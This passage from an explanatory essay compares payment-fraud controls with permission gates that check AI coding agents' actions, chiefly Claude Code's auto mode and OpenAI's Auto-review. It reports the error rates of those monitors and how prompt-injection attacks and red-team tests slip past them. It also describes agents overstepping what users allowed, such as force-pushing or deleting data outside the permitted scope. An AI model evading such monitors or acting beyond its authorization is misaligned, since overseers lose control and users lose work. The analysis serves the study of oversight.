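The gate would still be good value at 2% precision. At $50 each, 4,000 false blocks cost $200,000. If the gate prevents 83 harmful actions, it pays for itself as long as they would have cost more than about $2,400 each on average. Losing the 48,000 orders in the earlier example would cost $960,000. The $50 estimate may also be too high, since an agent can often find a safe alternative without involving the developer.

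However, false blocks accumulate over a long task. If each gated action has a 0.4% chance of being falsely blocked, a task with 100 such actions has a 33% chance of at least one false block, and a task with 500 has an 87% chance. These figures assume that false blocks are independent. In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so more tasks would finish without one and others would have several. A shopper buying one phone risks a false decline only once, so an operator whose agents work alone overnight may want a lower false-block rate than would be acceptable for payments.

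### When the loss is vast and nobody has seen it

The cost rule becomes hard to use for the worst actions. A company that has never had an agent leak all of its source code might guess that a leak would cost $10 million, or $10 billion. With C at $50, the first guess gives a threshold of 1 in 200,000 and the second gives 1 in 200 million.

Either threshold would stop nearly all work. In the example above, 17 of the roughly 996,000 actions that the gate allows are dangerous, or about 1 in 59,000. If each dangerous action would cause a loss of more than about $2.9 million, the cost rule would block even the actions that the gate allows. Sending all the allowed actions to a $5 review that stops 89% of harms raises that limit only to about $24 million. That figure is optimistic, because a second model will probably miss some of the same dangerous actions as the first.

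A gate with finer scores could still let through an action such as reading a public web page. But the cost rule would allow this only if the company knew that the chance of disaster was below one in many millions, and experience can't establish that quickly. If the company's agents have taken n actions without a disaster, it can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After a million such actions, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 330,000. Supporting a limit of 1 in 200 million would take 600 million actions without a disaster.

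Both p and L are guesses, and the decision depends entirely on them. Someone who fears a larger loss can justify blocking almost any action by multiplying L by ten, and someone in a hurry can justify allowing it by dividing p by ten.

Operators can still use the rule in reverse, to find the value of L that a threshold implies. If a gate blocks only when the chance of harm is above 1%, and a wrong block costs $50, the operator is in effect valuing the harm at 99 × $50, or $4,950. An operator who thinks the company's source code is worth far more than that should lower the threshold, even without knowing the right figure. A false-positive budget also implies a value for L, so choosing one still requires a guess, but the budget limits how much work that guess can disrupt.

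One reply is to give each class of action its own budget. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* gives merchants similar advice: a limit on rapid purchases that suits the average customer may be too strict for loyal big spenders and too lenient for newcomers. For a million agent actions, the budgets might look like this, with invented figures:

| Class of action | Number | Budget | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
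| Reading | 900,000 | 0.01% | 90 |
| Changes that are easy to undo | 99,000 | 0.5% | 495 |
| Deleting live data or publishing | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

The total is 785 false blocks, compared with 4,000 under a single rate of 0.4%. Yet the gate can be fifty times as strict about the most dangerous class, because it contains so few actions. The weak point is sorting actions into classes, since a gate that mistakes the live database for the test copy will put the delete command in the middle row. A cautious operator would treat any deletion as targeting the live database until the gate has looked up the address.

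Another response is to ban some classes of action outright, as Anthropic does when it instructs Claude Code's gate never to approve sending secrets to outsiders. Deciding on a ban requires much less knowledge of L. If 1 in 1,000 actions in a class is harmful and a wrong block costs $50, banning the class is cheaper than allowing it once L exceeds $49,950. The operator doesn't need to know whether L is $10 million or $10 billion, but does need a rough idea of the base rate.

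Bans work best on actions that are easy to recognise and that agents seldom need. Banning the 1,000 actions in the table's last row would cost up to $50,000 per million actions if people then had to do the legitimate ones by hand. Banning all shell commands would prevent a coding agent from doing most of its work. A wrong block can also cost far more than $50. If an agent is trying to shut down a server that an intruder is using, the harm from blocking it could also be vast and unobserved.

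The remaining option is to cap L, with measures such as delayed deletion and narrower access. If these limit the worst loss to $10,000, the threshold rises to about 0.5%, or 1 in 200. The gate can then allow most ordinary work, and the operator can check its scores against experience. If the scores are accurate, about ten of every 2,000 actions that score 0.5% will be harmful, so the check needs only a hundredth of the data that a threshold of 1 in 20,000 requires. Card issuers start from roughly this position, because a single fraudulent payment can cost them little more than its amount. A company can put its database in a similar position with a backup that the agent can't delete. It can't cap the loss from a published customer list in a comparable way, so publishing is a better candidate for a ban.

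## Extra checks and delays for doubtful payments

A bank that is unsure about a payment can ask the customer for further proof, or hold the money while somebody investigates. If the payment is legitimate, either step usually does less harm than refusing it. Either step can also give the bank evidence it did not have when it calculated the risk score.

One good candidate for extra checks or a delay is a 3:10 a.m. attempt to buy a €900 phone with a Spanish card, on a device that had used six other cards in an hour.

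### Asking the cardholder

Online shops and card issuers run such checks through 3-D Secure, a standard shared by the big card networks. The three domains in its name are the shop and its bank, the issuer, and the network that connects them.

Before the shop requests payment authorization, it sends the issuer details of the purchase and the buyer's device, which the issuer uses to score the risk. If the risk looks low, the issuer can accept the buyer as genuine without contacting them. For the €900 phone, the issuer would probably send a message to the cardholder's banking app showing the shop's name and the amount, and ask for a fingerprint. If the cardholder approves, the issuer returns a cryptographic code to the shop, which attaches it to the usual authorization request. The issuer can still decline that request, for example because the account doesn't have enough money. If a payment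 that passed the check turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer usually bears the loss instead of the shop.

The risk score depends on how the purchase compares with earlier ones. The message in the app instead checks whether the buyer has the cardholder's phone and fingerprint, which a thief who bought a list of card numbers doesn't have.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of every 1,000 purchases like this one are fraudulent. The check stops 98% of the thieves. It also stops 5% of the real cardholders, who have a flat battery or give up. In total, it stops 294 frauds and 35 good purchases. Of the 671 purchases that go through, 6 are fraudulent, or just under 1%. If the issuer had refused all 1,000, it would have stopped the last 6 frauds but also blocked 665 more good purchases.

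The check works because cardholders pass it 95% of the time and thieves only 2% of the time. If both groups passed equally often, the issuer would learn nothing from a pass.

### The European limits on skipping the check

European law makes strong customer authentication the default for electronic payments. The customer has to give two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For a remote payment, the resulting code is tied to the amount and the payee, so a criminal who intercepts it can't use it to send more money or pay someone else.

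There are several exemptions, including small contactless payments and transfers between a customer's own accounts at one bank. The most relevant one here is for payments with a low risk score. Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a payment provider, such as a bank, skip strong authentication for a remote payment under three conditions:

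- The provider's own fraud rate is no higher than a set limit.
- The amount is no higher than the ceiling that goes with that limit.
- A real-time analysis has found no warning signs, such as malware, abnormal spending, an unusual device or an abnormal location.

The provider must combine the customer's spending pattern, payment history and location, among other things, into a risk score for each payment. The limits are in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2017):

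| Payment of up to | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A credit transfer is a payment that the customer sends directly from a bank account. The €900 phone is too expensive for this exemption, no matter how safe the purchase looks.

Article 19, *Calculation of fraud rates*, defines the provider's fraud rate as

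fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments / value of all remote payments

Both values cover the last 90 days and include payments with and without strong authentication. Money that the provider later recovers still counts as fraud. Cardholders often have 120 days to dispute a payment, so the latest figure may understate fraud.

Providers disagreed about whether they could calculate a separate fraud rate for each price band. The European Banking Authority (EBA) answered in *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* that they cannot. A provider with a fraud rate of 0.10% across all its remote card payments can use the exemption only up to €100, even if it has almost no fraud between €100 and €250.

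For example, a provider that handles €1 billion of remote card payments in 90 days can have up to €1.3 million of fraud and still skip checks on payments up to €100. To skip checks on payments up to €500, it must keep fraud at or below €100,000.

Authenticated payments also count toward a provider's fraud rate, so the provider can use them to offset riskier ones. If half of its payments by value are authenticated and have a fraud rate of 0.02%, the other half can have a rate of 0.10% and the overall rate will be 0.06%, which is low enough for exemptions up to €250.

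The European limit caps the harm a provider lets through, while a false-positive budget caps the share of good payments it refuses. The two work differently when crime increases. Suppose attempted fraud makes up 0.5% of a provider's card payments by value and its checks miss a fifth of it, so its fraud rate is 0.10%. If attempts double, the rate rises to 0.20%, and the provider loses the exemption until it cuts its miss rate to 13%. Under a false-positive budget, the provider would keep refusing the same share of good payments while twice as much fraud got through.

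A harm budget has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't count the honest customers a provider inconveniences or turns away. A provider could meet the strictest limit by refusing half its customers, though competition discourages that because those customers can go elsewhere. A harm budget also requires enough fraud to measure. With €1 billion of payments, a provider can tell a fraud rate of 0.06% from one of 0.13%, but a company whose agents have never caused a disaster can't calculate a comparable rate.

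### Fraud with and without strong authentication

The EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB) collect fraud figures from providers across the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. According to the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), fraud came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than in 2023. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion and cards for €1.3 billion. Fraud made up a much larger share of the money sent by card (0.033%) than by credit transfer (0.001%).

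By value, providers applied strong authentication to 77% of electronic credit transfers and 64% of electronic card payments. By number, the share for cards was only 40%, mainly because of contactless payments in shops.

| Type of payment | Fraud rate without strong authentication, compared with the rate with it |
|---|---|
| Cards, within the EEA | Twice as high in 2024 |
| Cards, to merchants using a provider outside the EEA | Three times as high by value in 2024, four times by number |
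| Electronic money, within the EEA | Higher by value since 2023, and by number in all three years studied |
| Credit transfers | Lower |

The EBA and ECB point out that providers tend to apply authentication to larger or riskier credit transfers. Many of the transfers that skip it give criminals little chance to commit fraud, such as payments between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems. The result for credit transfers therefore does not mean that authentication causes fraud.

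The card figures have the same problem, and the bias could run in either direction. Some payments skip the check because they look safe, which should lower the fraud rate in the unauthenticated group. Others skip it because the buyer isn't there to respond, as when a merchant charges a stored card, and these have more fraud than average. The comparison also mixes payments in shops with remote ones, which had a fraud rate 13 times as high. So strong authentication probably reduces card fraud, but the figures don't show by how much.

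The difference between regions is even bigger. Card fraud was about 17 times as high as for domestic payments when the merchant's provider was outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication. But fraud was also much higher outside the EEA among payments that did have strong authentication, so much of the difference must have other causes, such as criminals preferring foreign shops.

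The figures also give some idea of how well risk scores choose which payments can skip the check. Remote card payments exempted as low-risk had a fraud rate of 0.09% in the first half of 2024 and 0.08% in the second. The rate for all remote card payments was 0.091%, so the exempted payments were about as risky as the average. The scores may still have helped, because the average includes many payments that strong authentication had made safer. Payments exempted without the scores would probably have had more fraud.

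A provider with that average rate could use the low-risk exemption only up to €100. Providers also reported 26% of their unauthenticated remote card payments as outside the scope of the law. The EBA and ECB doubt that all of these payments were out of scope and want further investigation. If providers are misclassifying payments, they are skipping the check without meeting any fraud limit.

### Customers who approve a criminal's payment

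Strong authentication shows that the right person approved a payment, but a criminal may have deceived that person. For instance, a caller pretends to be from the bank's fraud department and persuades a customer to move their savings to a "safe account". The customer logs in on their own phone, enters the amount and confirms with their fingerprint. Tying the authentication code to the amount and payee doesn't help, because the customer has chosen both.

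In the earlier example, a deceived customer passes the check about as often as any other customer, so the bank learns almost nothing from a pass. Asking a user to approve an agent's action has a similar weakness when the user shares the agent's mistaken belief.

Such deception accounted for 65% of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024. By number, its share rose from 55% to 71%. Criminals who target cards mostly use stolen card details, and deception makes up only about 9% of remote card fraud by value. In announcing these findings, the EBA (2025) concluded that manipulation of payers will require new countermeasures. Deception's share may be growing partly because strong authentication has made other kinds of theft harder.

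Customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost to credit-transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% of losses from card payment fraud. The EBA and ECB suggest that some providers may treat every payment that passes strong authentication as authorised by the customer, which can leave the customer without a refund. Customers bore about 59% of credit-transfer losses in Austria and more than 80% in most other countries.

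A bank has less reason to be cautious when it bears less of the loss from fraud. Suppose wrongly blocking a €5,000 transfer costs the bank €10. If the bank bore the whole loss from a fraud, then under the cost rule it would block the transfer when the chance of fraud is above 0.2%. If it bears only 15% of the loss, or €750, the threshold rises to 1.3%. A bank that considers only its own costs would therefore accept more than six times the risk. Making banks refund victims gives banks a reason to lower the threshold without anyone having to set it for them.

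### Holding a suspicious transfer

During a hold, the bank can call the customer, ask who they believe the money is for and explain how similar scams work. It can also contact the recipient's bank, which may know that the recipient's account is new or that other victims have sent money to it. If more suspicious payments appear during the hold, the bank can use that evidence before the money leaves the customer's account.

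British banks used to have until the end of the next business day to process or refuse a transfer. They can now take up to 72 hours more, according to the UK government's announcement, *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*. The details are in HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, in force since 30 October 2024. The regulations cover payments in pounds within the UK that the payer has authorised and sends directly, so they exclude card payments that start with the merchant.

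Suppose a customer orders a transfer on Monday morning:

- By the end of Tuesday, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer has acted fraudulently or dishonestly. Otherwise it can't use the longer delay.
- Also by the end of Tuesday, it must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the customer needs to do, unless telling them would be unlawful.
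- By the end of Friday at the latest, the delay must end. The bank must release the money sooner if it has established that the payment should go ahead.

The bank also has to cover any charges or interest that the customer owes because of the delay, even if it never makes the payment. If a held transfer makes a customer late with a credit card bill, the bank pays the late fee. It doesn't have to compensate a customer who misses a profitable investment.

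A high risk score may not be enough to justify a hold. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, says in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. Someone buying a car may make the largest transfer of their life to a stranger. The bank can ask questions about such a payment, but to hold it the bank needs an objective factual basis, which is more than speculation and less than certainty. The FCA dropped a list of risk factors from its draft after firms objected that the list would miss new kinds of fraud and encourage them to delay any payment that matched an item on it.

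A hold can still fail if the customer trusts the criminal more than the bank. Firms told the FCA that a customer whose bank refuses a payment may make it through another bank. The final guidance therefore confirms that banks may use the hold to talk customers out of making the payment at all.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often banks use these holds, how many scams they prevent or how many honest payments they delay, so we can't calculate the precision of the holds. The FCA expects banks to record the grounds, length and outcome of each hold, and said in 2024 that it planned to collect data from them.

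Scam losses fell at about the same time, but another policy could also explain the fall. On 7 October 2024, three weeks before the new rules on holds, banks had to start refunding most victims of this kind of scam, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of scams over the UK's main instant-transfer system was about 21% lower per month after that date than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. (APP stands for authorised push payment, a transfer that the victim approves.) The number of scam payments fell by 12%, then rose again in spring and summer 2025.

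Frontier Economics attributes the fall at least partly to the refund rule, because banks reported investing in better controls and those with the most fraud improved the most. The second reason is weaker than it seems, since banks with unusually high fraud one year tend to have less the next anyway. The slides for its *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) list the rules on holds as outside the study. Holds may also have contributed to the fall, but the study can't separate the effects of holds and refunds.

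UK Finance, the banks' trade association, objects that the evaluation undercounts scams that victims take a long time to recognise, such as romance and investment scams. Frontier Economics accepts that it can't yet assess these. A hold might also help most with these scams. According to UK Finance, victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what is happening, so a conversation that persuaded them to stop at the second or third payment would prevent most of the payments.

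### Investigators and their queue

Investigators have to make those calls, and there are far fewer of them than doubtful payments. In the Worldline data that Carcillo and colleagues used, there were 100 checks a day and about 400 fraudulent payments. The company set the number of checks based on its costs and how it organised the work.

With a fixed number of checks, the share of fraud that investigators can find has a ceiling:

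recall = precision × checks per day / frauds per day

If 30 of the 100 checks found a fraud, the investigators would catch 7.5% of the 400 frauds. Even if every check found one, they would catch only 25%. The limit may be somewhat higher, because one stolen card can have several fraudulent payments. A better model raises precision, but only more checks can raise the limit. Carcillo and colleagues therefore judge a fraud detector by its precision among the top 100 alerts rather than by how well it ranks all of a day's payments.

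A queue also causes delays. Suppose a bank holds 120 transfers a day and its investigators can clear 100. The backlog grows by 20 a day, and after 20 business days it contains four days' work. A British bank would then start to reach the legal limit before anyone had looked at a payment, and would have to release or refuse it on the original evidence. A criminal could cause the same problem by making many suspicious small payments to hide a large one. To prevent this, the bank has to hold fewer payments, hire more investigators or shorten each investigation.

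Language models might help with the last of these. In *FIA Framework*, Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025) describe a system of cooperating agents that investigates card alerts. They believe it is the first of its kind. The system is built on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. One agent plans each step, a second writes and runs code to search the payment records, and a third interprets any charts the code produces. When the planning agent decides that more evidence is unlikely to change its assessment, other agents write a report and judge whether the payment was fraudulent.

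In the researchers' example, a payment takes place 500 miles from the cardholder's home. The system maps the card's payments from the past week and finds two clusters, one near home and one near the suspicious payment. The cardholder may be travelling, or a thief may be using the card in another city, so the system then examines both places.

The researchers first tested it on 500 payments from each of two synthetic datasets, half of them fraudulent. The version that could read charts caught 98.4% of the fraud in one dataset and 99.2% in the other. In the first, it wrongly flagged about 6 of the 250 legitimate payments, a false-positive rate of 2.4%. That rate would be far too high for checking every payment, because if one in 1,000 payments were fraudulent, only about 4% of those flagged would be fraud.

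A second test was closer to how a bank might use the agents. The researchers ran an ordinary fraud model on about 500,000 payments in each dataset and gave the agents only the 1,500 with scores nearest the threshold. Checking this 0.3% of payments raised the share of fraud caught from 68.0% to 74.3% in one dataset and from 68.7% to 79.0% in the other, and removed some false alarms. Sending only the uncertain cases for review makes sense here, as it did in the calculation of when review is worthwhile.

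These results may not carry over to a real bank. Simulated fraud can follow simpler patterns than real fraud, and the researchers had to remove the word "fraud" from merchants' names in one dataset. Two other language models assessed the reports instead of human investigators. They rated every piece of evidence as relevant, which suggests that their ratings were lenient.

An investigation is also much slower than a risk score. On average, it took six or seven steps, and the version that planned and read charts processed more than 200,000 input tokens. That is too slow while a shopper waits at a till, but it could fit within a hold of several hours. It would be less useful against scams, because the payment records don't show what the caller told the customer, and somebody would still have to ask.

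## Gates that check agent actions before they run

Some coding agents have gates that similarly use a quick check for most actions and a slower one for doubtful cases. The best documented is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because Anthropic has published its design and error rates. Without auto mode, Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. From version 2.1.283, it is the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

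### How auto mode decides

Suppose the agent tidying the test database proposes four actions: reading a file that describes the tables, editing a script in the project folder, listing the tables with a shell command, and deleting all the orders.

Auto mode lets the agent read files without a check, because reading is on a built-in list of actions that can't change anything. Users can also allow particular commands, such as one that formats code. But auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run anything, such as one that allows every Python command, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the check.

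The edit to the script also goes ahead unchecked. Programmers normally keep a project's files under version control, which records every change, so they can review the edit later and reverse it.

The classifier checks both shell commands, as well as web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project. In the first stage, a language model is told to "err on the side of blocking" and gives a one-word answer. It would probably allow the command that lists the tables and flag the one that deletes the orders.

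In the second stage, the same model receives the same input, except that the final instruction now tells it to reason before answering. Only flagged actions reach this stage, so most avoid the delay. The model compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block. These cover destroying data or sending it to outsiders, weakening security, trusting unknown code, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. It then looks for exceptions, such as installing software the project already lists as a requirement, and checks whether the user authorized the action.

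If the second stage blocks the deletion, the software sends the agent a refusal with the reason and tells it to look for a safer approach instead of a way around the block. The agent might then ask the developer which tables it may empty. Because the agent can continue after a refusal, a wrong block usually leads to just one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode goes back to asking the user about each action. If Claude Code is running without a user, it stops instead.

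An agent can also hand part of its task to a second agent. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's request would normally be, so they look authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions before the handover. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and adds a warning to its results if something looks wrong.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

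The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes everything else, including the agent's own comments and the results of its earlier calls.

An agent's comments can be persuasive and wrong. In the delete example, the agent would probably write, mistakenly, that it is connected to the test database, and a classifier that read this might repeat the mistake. To finish its task, an agent could also argue that the user had already approved a step. Without the comments, the classifier has to base its judgment on the command.

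Anthropic removes the results of earlier calls from the classifier's input mainly to protect it from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. The agent still reads these pages and files, so a separate program scans them first and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attack.

Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's comments and the results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Removing the user's messages as well led to the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

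The drawback is that the classifier misses facts that appear only in the results. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never named it, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. In the delete example, it would receive the command that listed the tables but not the list, which might have shown that the database was live. Lookups, such as auto mode's check of whether a repository is public, can supply some of the missing facts.

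### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested the gate on real calls by its own staff, real cases where an agent trying to help did more than the user had allowed, and invented attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Test | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives on real calls | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overreaching | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on invented data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

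The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it always reduces false positives and increases misses. In these tests, it released about 95% of the harmless actions it received and 11% of the overreaching ones.

The second stage prevents about 810 wrong blocks for every 10,000 harmless actions. At $50 per wrong block and one dangerous action in 10,000, as assumed earlier, it is worth using only if the average harm from a dangerous action is below about $390,000. Losing the 48,000 orders would cost more than twice that. But using only the first stage for every action would be impractical, because an agent would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 235 harmless actions. An operator could instead treat the first stage's answer as final only for the few actions that affect live data.

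The 17% miss rate for overreaching actions is very uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%, and narrowing it to three percentage points either side would take about 600 cases. The false-positive rate is much more precise, because 40 wrong blocks in 10,000 calls give a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

The confidence interval is also valid only if the 52 cases are typical. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same cases to tune the first stage, so it may do worse than 6.6% on new ones.

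Later figures from customers don't show how often the gate is right. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 have included a refusal, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is having a real effect. But if a typical session had about 26 checked actions, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce a refusal in about 10% of sessions even if no action was dangerous.

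### Recognising the danger but misreading consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project's code). The agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of those changes and can destroy a colleague's work. Force-pushing is one way to clean up a PR, but nothing in the request shows that the user had accepted that risk. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as permission for the new action.

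A classifier that is better at spotting danger would not fix these mistakes, because it would still have to determine how much a request such as "tidy the test database" permits.

Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits. A stricter reading of consent blocks more actions that users want, because people seldom list every step they are willing to accept. Asking the user would often resolve this, but auto mode exists to avoid such interruptions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

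### A test with deliberately ambiguous requests

In April 2026, Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on requests that didn't make clear what the user had consented to. They wrote 128 requests for routine work such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each had a clear goal but left something open, such as which items the agent could act on or how many others the action might affect. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each one with an answer key.

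The gate missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets (confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because the classifier received only 160 of the 253 actions. The other 93 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows unchecked. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes the same exemption in a later version of Claude Code. Version control lets people reverse these edits, but that doesn't help if another system acts on the edited file first.

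The classifier still failed to block 70.3% of the unpermitted actions it did receive, and it blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Because it blocked about three in ten actions in both groups, its decisions carried almost no information about what the user had authorized.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's 17% because the two tests used different kinds of cases. In each of Anthropic's 52 cases, somebody had noticed that the agent overreached, which is easier when the conversation shows what the user wanted. Ji and colleagues deliberately removed that information, and they too attribute the gap to the different workload.

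The miss rate in everyday use depends on how often dangerous actions follow ambiguous requests. If a quarter of dangerous actions did, and the two tests' miss rates for clear and ambiguous requests held in practice, the gate would miss about 33% of them. Nobody has measured that share, and it probably varies a lot between a developer who writes detailed instructions and one who types "clean this up".

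### Hardening against attacks

Anthropic later tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. In a two-week project, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld others. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the systems it was protecting.

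Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The set Apollo withheld is the better test, because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to fit it. On that set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. If the miss rate had started at 12% on this set too, it would have ended at about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to apply to new attacks.

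The attacks were much more malicious than anything Claude normally does, so the 7% doesn't replace the earlier 17%. An attack that steals a password may be easier to recognise than a helpful agent that deletes one more branch than it should.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox. It can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without asking, but it needs permission for anything else, such as most network access. The Auto-review feature gives these decisions to a second agent instead of the user. The first agent's limits stay the same, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Auto-review*.

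*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

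The reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, or 0.07% of all actions. The 0.9% is a false-positive rate only if the staff were right to approve those requests, and people tend to approve almost everything. In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. Including injections that attempted deletion or tampering lowered the second figure to 90.2%, though the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious.

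OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate on overreaching actions isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic, Anthropic's were real, and the two gates receive different actions. Auto-review never checks what happens inside the sandbox, so an agent can still destroy everything in the folder it is allowed to edit. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security.

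In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs compared the two products in a study that Anthropic commissioned. It used 72 prompt-injection scenarios and ran each one ten times:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a gate | Attacks that succeeded with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The comparison mostly measures the models rather than the gates. Claude almost never followed the planted instructions even without a gate, so auto mode had few attacks to stop. Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 69%, which is stronger evidence that the gate itself helped. The 0% result is also less certain than 720 attempts suggest, because ten runs of the same scenario are not independent.

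The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so it left out safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. The comparison provides no evidence about overreaching, which is a different problem from prompt injection.

### When nobody has stated the limits

A newer test covers both products and helps explain the high miss rates from April. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 ambiguous requests to Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Claude Code's gate missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%.

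Claude Code's gate missed 13 of 24 actions, a sample too small to show that auto mode has improved since April. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, the gate missed 10 and then 16. Whether it catches a borderline action therefore depends partly on chance.

The miss rate also doesn't measure how often an agent proposes out-of-scope actions. Codex proposed 84 and Claude Code 24. As a result, 54 of Codex's 128 tasks ended with an out-of-scope change, compared with 13 of Claude Code's and 24 of Qwen Code's.

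To find the cause of the misses, the researchers tried stronger models, which didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Switching Claude Code to Claude Opus 5.5 cut its misses from 10 to 1, but only because that model refused to answer in the second stage, and auto mode blocks an action when it gets no answer. The switch also raised false positives from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions. Giving the models more facts about each target didn't reduce misses overall.

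The main problem was that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared nowhere in the request or in the results of earlier calls. A user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files, but under the answer key, it may delete only that user's files. Even with data on who owns each file, a gate can't enforce that limit unless it is given the rule.

So the researchers added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch. They then submitted the same actions to the gates again:

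| Gate | Misses before | Misses after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Unlike a change of threshold, stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, because it gave the gates information they had lacked.

Many of Codex's remaining misses were actions that its reviewer approved despite rating them as poorly authorized. The reviewer rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. The request had ruled these actions out, though approving such actions may be sensible when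 a request's limits are vague.

Clear limits also make the results of earlier calls more useful. In a separate test that ran several models through the same checking procedure, misses fell from 9% to 2% when the models could read those results. For cancelled jobs, they fell from 60% to 4%, because a job's owner often appears only in an earlier search. This is a drawback of Anthropic's decision to remove the results. But Yang and colleagues didn't test the gate against prompt injection, which is Anthropic's main reason for removing them.

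Stating the limits improved the agents' performance even more than the gates'. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks this way, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Claude Code reached the right final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

Real users may not do as well, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key. A developer who doesn't know that a colleague's files are in the same folder won't think to exclude them. A company could write some limits once for everybody, such as "never change anything in the live environment". That would cover the delete command if the gate could determine which environment the address belonged to.

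### Fast rules in Aegis

Most of these checks need a language model, which takes time and can misread a request. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) uses fixed rules instead. It extracts the text from a tool call, compares it with 22 patterns from known kinds of attack, and applies any policies the operator has written. It then allows the call, blocks it, or pauses the agent for up to five minutes while a person decides.

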